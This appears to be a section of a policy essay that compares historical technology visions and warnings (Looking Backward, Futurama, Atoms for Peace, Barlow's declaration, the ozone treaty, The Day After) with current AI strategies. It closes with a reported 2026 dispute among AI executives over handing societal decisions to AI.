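Few AI scenario projects have tried to build agreement among rivals. Small groups of people who already share a worldview usually write the scenarios, then publish them for everyone else to argue about. At Mont Fleur, people whose parties were fighting each other argued over the scenarios before publishing them. An equivalent for AI would bring American and Chinese officials, company heads and their critics together for three long weekends, without asking them to sign an agreement.

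## What did earlier technological utopias achieve?

The AI scenarios are too recent for us to know what they will lead to. Older visions of technology have had between 30 and 138 years to produce results, long enough for historians to debate them. Four of the best known are a novel, a car company's exhibit, a president's speech and an online manifesto. Two famous warnings, about the ozone layer and nuclear war, make a useful comparison.

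Unlike the experiments, these cases include institutions' decisions and their outcomes, but it is harder to tell whether a vision caused them.

### Which visions people remember

People mostly remember visions that came true or failed badly. After Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) became a bestseller, American writers published well over a hundred utopian novels in a dozen years, and hardly anyone reads them now. If most of them changed nothing, a study of Bellamy alone would greatly overstate the influence of utopian novels.

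Luck can also make a vision famous, as it may have done for some of Shell's scenarios. If a hundred companies each build a different model of future transport, one will probably resemble what governments later build, even if no official ever saw it.

Warnings have the same problem. Many people already credit the ozone scare and the nuclear film with changing policy, so these examples probably make fear look more effective than it usually is.

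Six cases can't show how often visions or warnings work, but they can show how one might work, or that one had no effect because the decision had already been made. The best evidence is the order of events, the reasons decision-makers gave at the time, and whether somebody with money or votes wanted the same thing anyway.

### Bellamy and the Nationalist clubs

In Bellamy's novel, a rich young man from Boston falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000. The nation now owns all industry. Everyone works in an "industrial army" from the age of 21 to 45 and gets an equal share of what the country produces, as credit on a card. Poverty and most crime have disappeared. There is some new technology, such as live concerts that people can listen to at home by telephone, but the abundance comes mainly from ending the waste of competition.

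According to Places Journal's *The Splendor of Our Public and Common Life*, Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* was the third best-selling American book of its time, and it turned middle-class readers into radical reformers. In late 1888 they founded the first Nationalist club, named after the plan to nationalise industry. The clubs soon spread across the country and attracted well-known writers such as William Dean Howells. University of Groningen's *A biography of Edward Bellamy (1850-1897)* adds that the socialist Laurence Gronlund stopped distributing his own book and endorsed Bellamy's vision instead.

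No experiment on imagined societies has recorded mobilisation of this kind. The laws that followed were much more modest than the novel's proposals. Nationalists in Massachusetts campaigned for an 1891 law that let towns own their gas and electricity works. Many also joined the new People's Party, or Populists, who wanted public ownership of the railways and telegraphs. Bellamy endorsed the party's candidates, published articles supporting it, and stood as one of its presidential electors in 1892. The Populists won more than a million votes that year and carried four states, but they never took national power, and the United States did not nationalise its industry.

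Howells said that Bellamy's novel "virtually founded the Populist Party", but he was a club member himself, and the party had other origins. CommonWealth Beacon's *Looking Backward at 2000* notes that waves of strikes and a farmers' revolt had already begun in the 1880s, before Bellamy published. The party was strongest in the West, where readers had been most enthusiastic about the book. Western farmers also had heavy debts and hated the railways, which could explain both their votes and their enthusiasm for the book.

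In 1935, the philosopher John Dewey, the historian Charles Beard and the essayist Edward Weeks each ranked *Looking Backward* second, after Marx's *Capital*, among the most influential works of the previous fifty years. The rankings show that educated Americans thought highly of the book, which is some evidence that it influenced ideas but not that it influenced any particular law.

Kopp's study of Oregon provides more precise, local evidence of Bellamy's influence. Kopp found that it was sometimes direct, as when readers set up clubs or settlements based on the book, but more often indirect. The book and its movement brought together people who wanted different reforms, including trade unionists, farmers' groups, temperance campaigners and supporters of a single tax on land. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a shared vision helps people coordinate.

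*Looking Backward* is weakest at explaining how its utopia comes about. Companies merge until only one is left, the nation takes it over, and nobody resists because public opinion already supports the change. Bellamy left out the owners, who in real life would fight the takeover. He also disliked political campaigning, the ordinary way to beat them. According to *Talking Politics* (Edward Bellamy House, 2022), he did not want the Nationalist clubs to become "campaign clubs", although he hoped the Populists' success would help his cause. The clubs had faded by the mid-1890s.

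Not everyone on the left wanted to live in Bellamy's Boston. The English socialist William Morris found it so regimented that he wrote a rival utopia, *News from Nowhere* (1890), in which people live in a green country and enjoy making things by hand. When experimenters compared similar cities more than a century later, participants preferred the green one.

### General Motors and the highways

At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors' Futurama exhibit showed visitors a model of the United States in 1960. Moving chairs carried them a third of a mile past half a million miniature buildings and more than a million trees, according to NYC Urbanism's *Futurama, City of 1960*. Wide highways crossed the countryside and ran between skyscrapers. Futurama was the hit of the company's pavilion. The Henry Ford's museum page *Souvenir Brochure, General Motors Exhibit Building* (1939) describes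 a fair full of displays meant to persuade a Depression-weary public that the future could be rosy if people had faith.

Seventeen years later, Congress agreed to pay for the Interstate system, about 41,000 miles of such highways. Places Journal's *Rethinking the Interstates* describes Futurama as anticipating the system. The exhibit's designer, Norman Bel Geddes, had also turned his model into a proposal for a national network, and most of the proposal's elements match real roads.

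The resemblance doesn't show that Futurama had much to do with the decision. Three days before the fair opened, President Roosevelt sent Congress a report from the Bureau of Public Roads on a national network of highways. The Bureau's engineers had worked on the question without help from Bel Geddes. Car makers, truckers, oil companies, farmers and the engineers themselves had lobbied for main roads since the 1910s. The exhibit and the official plan probably looked alike because they drew on the same ideas.

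Congress approved the network in 1944 but provided no special fund to build it, and funding problems delayed it until 1956. Legislators then put fuel taxes into a trust fund that paid 90% of the cost, which suited the lobby, the states and the construction industry. President Eisenhower wanted the roads because he had spent two months crossing the country with an army convoy in 1919 and had admired the German motorways during the war.

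Futurama may still have helped by making the idea popular. Millions of people saw it, and some scholars think that shared expectations of this kind commit institutions to a technology before anyone formally decides on it. But the people who set the taxes and drew the routes had their own reasons, and historians can explain their decisions without Futurama.

The biggest difference between Bel Geddes's proposed network and the Interstates is that his main highways stayed outside cities, while many Interstates go straight through them. In 1955, the Bureau of Public Roads gave members of Congress a book of maps showing the new routes through their cities, which helped win urban votes. The need to win votes for funding influenced these routes more than Bel Geddes's vision did.

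Before the Interstates were built, General Motors' exhibit on the city of 1960 presented it as a benefit that planners had routed expressways to clear away slums and outmoded business districts. Building the Interstates displaced more than 475,000 households by federal estimates, many of them in Black neighbourhoods with little power to object. The exhibit also had nothing useful on car crashes, which killed about 50,000 Americans a year by the mid-1960s. Congress passed the first broad federal law on car safety in 1966, after the lawyer Ralph Nader published a frightening book about the car industry.

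### Atoms for Peace

Amodei likens his plan for sharing AI's benefits to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower launched in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States had previously tried to keep nuclear technology secret. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. He hoped this would also reduce the stock of material for bombs.

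The Atoms for Peace speech mobilised governments and scientists more than citizens. Four years later, countries set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It promotes nuclear power and runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to detect anyone diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Arms Control Association credits Atoms for Peace with the agency, the concept of safeguards, and the norm that countries without nuclear weapons should not get them.

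Atoms for Peace did not bring the disarmament it promised. Uranium contributions stayed small, and the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The Arms Control Association acknowledges that the programme also sped up the spread of nuclear technology, and that Israel, India and Pakistan diverted American help to military uses.

India's first nuclear test shows how this could happen:

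1. In the mid-1950s, Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later named CIRUS. The United States agreed to supply heavy water, which slows the neutrons in a reactor while absorbing very few of them. This lets the reactor run on natural uranium, so India did not need to enrich any.
2. India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not exist yet, and nobody sent inspectors to check.
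3. CIRUS started up in July 1960. In any such reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb.
4. India bought the design of a plant for extracting plutonium from an American company and opened it in 1964, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test*.
5. In May 1974, India set off a nuclear explosion. According to the Nuclear Museum, most of its plutonium came from CIRUS.

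According to Frontline, India called the test peaceful partly to get around its promise to Canada. Officials had foreseen the problem. The State Department's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), a cable sent on the day of the test, reports that the United States had reminded India of the terms in 1970. It also quotes a 1972 opinion from Canada's nuclear regulator that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as processing losses.

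India might well have built a bomb without Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. Sarkar's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* shows that France and India negotiated a reactor agreement in 1951, two years before the speech. Canada offered the CIRUS reactor under the Colombo Plan, an aid programme that also came before it. India's defeat by China in 1962 and China's bomb test in 1964 gave India a strong motive. But Carnegie Endowment (2024) says that India's programme depended on foreign help from the first reactor, contrary to the popular belief that it was self-reliant. Atoms for Peace probably helped India build a bomb sooner, but it seems unlikely to have created the wish for one.

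The Atoms for Peace vision had led to an international agency with inspectors, but the countries that sold nuclear technology did not seriously restrict their own sales until India's 1974 nuclear test frightened them. They then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their export rules, and Western sanctions slowed India's civilian nuclear programme for decades.

The lesson for Amodei's plan depends on what a coalition would share. Giving a country a nuclear reactor can help it make a bomb in a way that selling it the reactor's electricity cannot. Similarly, a coalition would take a smaller risk by giving other countries medicines designed by AI than by giving them the AI itself.

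### Barlow's independent cyberspace

On 8 February 1996, President Clinton signed a telecommunications law that restricted indecent material on the internet. The same day, John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996). He told the governments of the world, which he called "weary giants of flesh and steel", that they had no authority in cyberspace, and promised that people online would work out their own rules.

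Barlow's declaration spread quickly among internet users. American law then did leave the internet fairly free, and critics have blamed him for that. CircleID's *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance* describes the declaration as "a call to lawlessness disguised as liberty" that persuaded a generation to think of the internet as beyond the reach of law.

Section 230, the most important of these light-touch rules, can't have come from Barlow. It protects websites from being sued as the publisher of what their users post, and without it social media might not exist in its present form. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote it in 1995, and Clinton signed it as part of the law Barlow was attacking. Much of the internet's freedom therefore came from government legislation. According to Techdirt's *25 Years Later* (2021), most internet activists were not thinking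 about Section 230 the day Clinton signed it.

A lawsuit, not the declaration, defeated the restrictions on indecent material. Civil liberties groups, including Barlow's foundation, brought the case, and the Supreme Court struck the restrictions down in 1997. Barlow later acknowledged how much effort this kind of work took. Techdirt's *Also Turning 20 Years Old Today* quotes him as saying, "It wasn't a slam dunk and it isn't now", and that he would not have started the foundation if it had been.

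The declaration may have shaped how later politicians and engineers talked about regulation, but that is hard to measure, and the light rules have simpler explanations. The First Amendment limits Congress's power to regulate speech, politicians of both parties wanted a growing industry, and the industry wanted to be left alone. The vision was also easier to achieve than one that called for a network of highways, because it required only that governments do nothing.

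Barlow named governments as the obstacle to a free internet and overlooked companies. Open Casebook's *Day One* argues that Section 230 allowed the rise of platforms whose design ran counter to his vision, because their owners, rather than their users, make the rules. By 2020, there had been numerous attempts in Congress to amend the section, and civil liberties groups were among its defenders (Cox, 2020).

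### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the gases in most refrigerators and spray cans. They are cheap, don't burn and aren't poisonous. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can then destroy many molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light causes more skin cancer and harms crops and sea life.

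In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. They later strengthened the treaty to phase out these CFCs and extended it from 8 chemicals to more than 90. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. Of the six cases, this is the only one in which an international rule clearly prevented a disaster.

Governments acted against CFCs partly because scientists frightened the public and the public frightened politicians. American shoppers turned against spray cans in 1975, and large companies such as Johnson Wax dropped CFCs before any federal ban. Public warnings grew alarming again after British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. A campaigner warned of an emergency that would make Chernobyl look like a rubbish fire. Scientific American's *The Ozone Hole Showed Humans Could Damage Earth* replays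 a CBS news report from November 1986 that warned of 800,000 American cancer deaths over the next 88 years.

*The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005) gives a different account of the negotiations. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, insisted that his team never exaggerate the science, because opponents could use exaggerations against it. Most scientists at the time treated the ozone hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes, and the negotiators worked from models that predicted no worldwide ozone loss for at least twenty years. Benedick also thinks that environmental groups generally avoided apocalyptic language, though the Chernobyl remark suggests that he is too generous to them.

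Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* doubts that public fear mattered at all. In a poll taken just after the signing, ozone came 14th among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of Americans were seriously concerned about it. Newspapers also printed very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985, but that period falls between the panic over spray cans and most of the coverage of the hole, so it leaves out the times when people were most worried. The poll is better evidence, and it suggests that a government can sign a strong treaty without much public alarm at the time.

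Another doubt concerns money. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and had spent the 1970s fighting rules against them. Then, in September 1986, it came out in favour of international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain the change roughly as follows:

1. The spray-can scare cut American demand for CFCs and left manufacturers with too many factories. Prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade, so the business barely made money.
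2. DuPont had found possible replacements by the late 1970s, but expected them to cost five to ten times as much. No customer would pay that while CFCs were on sale, so the company stopped funding the research.
3. The ozone hole made strict American rules look inevitable. Rules in the United States alone would hurt DuPont and help its European rivals, as the ban on spray cans had done.
4. An international limit would bind the rivals too, and would force customers to buy the replacements. DuPont thought that its research skills would give it an advantage in that market.

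In this account, neither fear nor profit seems sufficient on its own. Without the scare, CFCs would have stayed profitable and DuPont would have had no law to worry about. The company would probably have kept fighting regulation if it had had no replacements to sell. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, likewise finds that leading chemical firms shaped governments' positions.

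This fits the research on frightening health messages, which finds that a warning works best when people also believe the response will work. In 1987 that belief was partly a gamble, because the treaty set targets that existing technology could not meet. Benedick writes that negotiators wanted to show companies that research into replacements would now be profitable. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes, and the costs turned out much lower than expected.

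Benedick contrasts this with climate change. He thinks some environmental groups exaggerated the case after the hot summer of 1988, provoked industry into fighting back, and left the public apathetic when disaster did not come as soon as predicted. Amodei explains the backlash against AI safety in much the same way. But industry had its own reasons to fight back in both cases, and unlike DuPont, fossil fuel companies had no cheap way to switch products.

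### A film about nuclear war

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and survivors die slowly of radiation. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how people tended to see in the film what they already believed, and how hotlines set up for distraught viewers stayed mostly quiet. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons had wrongly expected the film to win people over, so they got early copies and held viewing parties. Conservatives had made the same mistake and were horrified.

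Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and The Day After*, surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone before and after the film was broadcast, on the same evening. The film did not change people's views of nuclear arms. Unexpectedly, support rose slightly for President Reagan, whose weapons programme the freeze campaigners were trying to stop.

In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) questioned the same people two weeks before the film and again afterwards, asking about feelings as well as policy. Afterwards, people felt more passive about nuclear war and less able to help prevent it, yet they also said they were more likely to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the changes appeared even in people who hadn't seen it. Schofield and Pavelchak attributed this to the publicity, but the collapse of the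 superpowers' arms talks that week may also have contributed. The petition experiment on AI suggests that few of these intentions would have become action.

The most important claim about the film's influence concerns Reagan, who watched it at Camp David six weeks before it aired. He wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October that it "left me greatly depressed". In January 1984, after years of harsh language about the Soviet Union, he gave a speech stressing the two countries' common interest in avoiding war. Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in the president's rhetoric and policy. In 1987, Reagan signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles.

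Overpeck found that the film had no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. On the day Reagan saw it, he concluded in his diary that America must do everything it could to have a deterrent. In another *Diary Entry* (1983), for 18 November, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to use it as an argument for continuing his existing policy. His secretary of state made that case on the same channel straight after the broadcast. Overpeck adds that Reagan kept deploying new missiles in Europe and sped up research on his plan to shoot missiles down from space.

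Reagan had also shown his views earlier, declaring in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to the Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, he had hated nuclear weapons since 1945. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* argues that the January speech was a planned change of tactics, made once America had rebuilt its strength. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* credits critics of the arms race, who had brought huge crowds on to the streets. Each explanation suits the politics of the people who favour it.

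The film was also only one of several frights that autumn. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September. In November, NATO ran a nuclear exercise, Able Archer, that reportedly alarmed Soviet commanders, and on 18 November Reagan sat through a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles uses Warsaw Pact archives to argue that Soviet leaders never seriously feared an attack during the exercise. Even so, Reagan could have reacted to a danger that existed only in American reports. With four or five possible causes within about ten weeks, nobody can measure how much the film contributed. The historian Luc-André Brunet, interviewed in Open University's *The Day After 40 Years On*, calls the film one factor among many.

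David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained at the time that *The Day After* did not address how to prevent a nuclear war. He was defending his employer, but the weakness was real. The ozone scientists had named a chemical that people could stop buying, whereas the film's viewers learned that nuclear war would be horrible. They could conclude either that America needed fewer missiles or that it needed more.

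### What the six cases have in common

| Case | Promise or threat | Who responded | What followed | What the message left out | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Looking Backward* (1888) | Equality through public ownership | Middle-class reformers | Clubs, a state law on utilities, help for the Populists | Resistance from owners | Strikes and farmers' debts |
| Futurama (1939) | Fast roads everywhere | Millions of visitors | Highways, 17 years later | Crashes, and the cost to people in the way | Lobbying, fuel taxes, defence |
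| Atoms for Peace (1953) | Shared nuclear power and medicine | Governments and scientists | Reactors, an inspection agency, quicker routes to a bomb | How to enforce promises | National ambitions that came first |
| Barlow's declaration (1996) | An internet without governments | Internet users and activists | No law that historians can trace to it | The power of companies | Congress had already written the key law |
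| Ozone warnings (1974–1987) | Cancer and damage to nature | Shoppers, scientists, officials | A binding treaty that worked | At first, what would replace CFCs | DuPont's profits |
| *The Day After* (1983) | Nuclear war at home | Freeze campaigners, perhaps Reagan | No clear change in public opinion | How to prevent the war | Protests, other scares, Reagan's older views |

Visions may be better at getting technologies built than at getting them governed. Highways and reactors fit this pattern. Both had powerful backers, and tougher rules came only after crashes or an explosion had frightened people. The ozone treaty also fits, because its rules were the strongest of these cases and followed a warning.

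The other cases fit less well. Bellamy's vision was almost entirely about how to govern an economy, and it led people to organise far more than to build. Atoms for Peace produced an inspection agency as well as reactors. Eisenhower had proposed an agency from the start, whereas General Motors had no reason to put safety inspectors in its model. Perhaps hopeful visions can produce rules when their authors include them, and company exhibits seldom include any. This is a guess based on only one clear example.

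Money and power explain more of what happened than hope or fear does. The car industry backed the highways, governments wanted the reactors, and DuPont eventually supported the ozone treaty. Bellamy's readers had no comparable ally against the owners of American industry, and they won a law about gasworks. If AI follows the same course, visions that call for building will do well because investors already want to build, while a vision that includes strict safety rules will need support from a company or government that gains from them.

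A better test would avoid famous cases. A historian could list every proposal in the company exhibits at the 1939 fair, or in the American utopian novels of the 1890s, and work out what share were carried out. Comparing that share with the share for similar proposals that weren't presented as part of a vision would give the first real estimate of what the vision added.

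## Can a vision of technology narrow the choices left?

General Motors' Futurama probably changed few decisions, because the car industry and government engineers already wanted highways. But a vision can also affect decisions later, once organisations have committed to it by promising results, hiring people and spending money that could have gone elsewhere. Researchers who study this think a vision can rule out alternatives without anyone voting against them.

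### From promise to requirement

The sociology of expectations studies how claims about a technology's future affect the people who fund and build it. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that promises turn into requirements. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. An engineer says that a technology could do something useful. At this point it is one option among several.
2. A government or company accepts the claim and pays for work on it.
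3. The people who took the money have to show progress, so they set targets and dates. They now have to deliver what was only a possibility.
4. Rivals see the targets and start their own programmes in case the promise is true. Each can then justify its spending by pointing at the others.
5. Stopping would mean writing off the money, disappointing supporters and perhaps watching a rival succeed. People carry on even if they have begun to doubt the promise.

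This can happen even if everyone is honest and nobody is very hopeful. A company that gives the technology a 20% chance of working may still join in, because it could go bankrupt if the technology works and every other company has it.

One of van Lente's examples is the worldwide race for high-definition television. Japan's public broadcaster developed a system first, and European governments and manufacturers paid for a rival one because they feared losing the market for television sets. They abandoned it in 1993 after American companies had shown that digital television would be better, so even an expensive commitment can end. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, likewise point out that what people do doesn't always come to match what was promised.

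The heads of AI companies describe their position in similar terms. Umoh reports in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that they acknowledge AI could be catastrophic while racing to make it more powerful. Amodei argues that other companies would soon overtake any that stopped, and this argument is the fourth step in van Lente's process.

### Moore's law

A shared expectation can also do a lot of good. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised his prediction to a doubling every two years. No law of physics requires this pace, yet the industry roughly kept to it for decades.

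Part of the reason is that chipmakers depend on many suppliers. A new generation of chips needs new machines to print the circuits, new chemicals and new design software, which all come from different companies. A toolmaker starting a five-year project has to know that the chemicals will be ready when its machine is. From the early 1990s, the American chip industry published a roadmap that covered the next 15 years and gave the performance each part would need by each date. It marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade, and the last edition came out in 2016.

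The semiconductor roadmap worked much like Oettingen's mental contrasting, since it set out the goal and the obstacles side by side. Anyone could also check whether a chip met the roadmap's target for the number of transistors. Fear of rivals helped too, and in the late 1990s companies began releasing new generations of chips about every two years, although the roadmap had allowed three.

It is hard to say how much the roadmap achieved. Chips had followed Moore's prediction for more than 25 years before the first edition, and customers would have wanted faster computers anyway. The roadmap also failed to bind companies when the costs were poorly shared. Around 2012, chipmakers planned to move from 300-millimetre to 450-millimetre silicon wafers, but toolmakers would have had to pay for much of the change. The date kept slipping, and no factory mass-produces chips on the larger wafers today.

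Moore's law also concentrated research on making silicon transistors smaller. Another design might have done better with the same money, but nobody can know. A promise can therefore narrow choices without anyone noticing a loss, which makes the effect hard to prove.

### What governments say about AI

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and politics, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Jasanoff later defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to make possible. By that definition, one man's vision, such as Altman's "The Gentle Singularity," would become part of an imaginary if many people shared it and governments wrote it into their budgets and laws.

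Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, looked for imaginaries in 14 official documents on AI strategy from China, the United States, France and Germany, nearly all of them from 2017 to 2020. They read the documents closely and grouped the themes. All four governments made nearly the same argument:

- AI is a revolution that is coming whatever anyone does. President Macron said it would not happen in 50 or 60 years because it was happening already.
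- The country must adopt AI or fall behind. A German strategy paper warned that "the fast beat the slow".
- Nobody knows exactly how AI will turn out, so the country needs strong leaders to guide it.

The last point doesn't fit well with the first, because if AI sweeps over societies like a force of nature, leaders can't do much to guide it. Bareis and Katzenbach think this inconsistency is useful to politicians, because they can present the decision to adopt AI as already settled and still take credit for managing it.

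The governments wanted very different things from AI, however. Germany's documents emphasised manufacturing and ethics, and France's emphasised medicine, clean transport and a humanist mission. The Trump administration talked about free markets and American workers. The Chinese plan described systems that would detect "group cognition and psychological changes" among citizens and help maintain social stability. All four governments called AI inevitable, but that claim still left them a good deal of choice.

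Bareis and Katzenbach argue that the strategies could lead to lock-in, where early commitments make it hard to change course later. Politicians who have promised results and spent money look foolish if they stop. In the abstract they write as if lock-in had already happened, but in the article they say only that it might, and that resistance and unforeseen obstacles often get in the way. They did not track what happened to the budgets or laws afterwards.

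Warnings can present a single path too. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. MIRI thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, while DAIR concentrates on AI's present harms to marginalised people. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's own remedy. MIRI wants a global "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR wants communities to have power over research, including the power to refuse a technology.

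This stretches the idea of inevitability, because MIRI's warning has the same form as "We will crash unless you brake", which tells the driver that she has a choice. Oldenburg and Papyshev also assumed part of their answer by setting out to study how the groups present AI's future as inevitable, and they read only one text from each group. Their better point is that a warning can leave room for just one response. A government that fully accepted MIRI's account would have little reason to consider anything milder than a halt.

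They also find similar assumptions in the policies of the European Union, Britain, the United States and others. But they say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that later researchers interview the people involved.

### Rules dropped and rules made

Both studies analyse language, which can't show that a vision closed off a choice. To establish that, a researcher would need to find an option that officials had seriously considered, confirm that they dropped it, and rule out other causes such as lobbying or an election. A few cases in AI policy could be tested this way.

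The clearest example of a government dropping an AI rule comes from the United States. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a threshold above nearly every model of the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and wrote in its replacement that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". This stated reason matches the vision of a race that Bareis and Katzenbach describe. But Trump's party had promised before the election to repeal the order, and many of its supporters dislike regulation in general. If Harris had won, the order would probably have survived, even with the same companies and much the same talk of a race.

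California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for the ability to cause a catastrophe and to be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The option of regulating these developers returned in a weaker form a year later, when Newsom signed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

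In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Some supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win the AI race. The provision was an open attempt to close off choices, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Europe provides the best evidence against a strong version of lock-in. France and Germany had both called AI an unavoidable revolution, and both had young companies that hoped to compete with American ones. In November 2023 they joined Italy in proposing that the EU's AI Act rely on codes of conduct for general-purpose models instead of binding rules. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 included binding rules for these models anyway, and banned some uses of AI.

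These cases suggest that talk of a race helps weaken or delay rules, but companies are often pushing for the same result, and the effort often fails. Lock-in seems more likely in spending than in law, because a president can repeal an order in a day, while nobody can get back the cost of a data centre, and its owners will keep wanting customers for it.

Social Europe argues that the real gap in AI governance is between people who already want rules and institutions that haven't yet made them. Polls support the claim that people want rules, at least in the United States. But they don't show that optimistic visions hold institutions back. Drafting rules is slow, and companies pay people to argue against them, which could also explain the delay.

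### Who promotes optimistic visions

Andreessen's 2023 manifesto is the most extreme of the well-known optimistic texts. He writes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem. He says markets are how we take care of "people we don't know", and he treats critics as Luddites or communists. He rejects the idea that technology follows a fixed course, but Oldenburg and Papyshev point out that letting companies build is the only route to prosperity he allows. His firm invests in AI companies, so he would gain if they were left to build.

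In August 2025 his firm also joined Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and others in backing Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million. The fund supports candidates who want light national rules in place of stricter state laws. Money like this can affect legislation whether or not voters believe in a bright future, so fewer rules after 2025 wouldn't by themselves show that the manifesto had an effect.

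Company leaders have other reasons to publish visions, such as attracting investors and staff, and many of them believe what they write. O'Sullivan (2025) sees more calculation in these visions, arguing in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the industry's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Anyone who believes both claims will want to help the companies rather than restrain them.

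According to Social Europe, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, promises that AI will make work optional and money unnecessary within five to ten years. Yet he also expects people to become something like pet Labradors to a superintelligence.

OpenAI now publishes visions regularly. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) launched a company blog in August on how to restructure free society so that people keep their rights and agency as AI advances. This question is better than most because it concerns who holds power, which the lists of cures leave out. The posts give their writers' views, so they don't commit OpenAI to any answer.

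### The dispute of November 2026

Dean Ball, who wrote that post, heads OpenAI's "strategic futures" team and used to advise the White House on AI. At Harvard in October 2026, he attacked what he called the industry's "silent consensus", the belief that AI will take over running companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, though they don't agree it is good.

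In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who was helping to build superintelligence. He told her that a benevolent AI ruling over humanity was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option after superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point".

Ball replies that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. That is a fair point about speed, though jobs could still disappear later. He accepts that he might be wrong, and that much of liberal political thought may have to change if companies run entirely by AI start to outcompete those run by people. He also said that society lacks "a positive vision for our institutional future".

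Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made similar statements in November without naming Anthropic. Altman said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control", it was "a terrible sales pitch". Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Much of this came from unnamed sources, but Mills also cited Amodei's public statements. In February, he had told the *New York Times* that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had imagined an economy in which AI systems give people resources according to what the systems think is worth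 rewarding. Mills noted that he had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An old presentation slide disclosed in a lawsuit described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, on which his views are mixed. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report.

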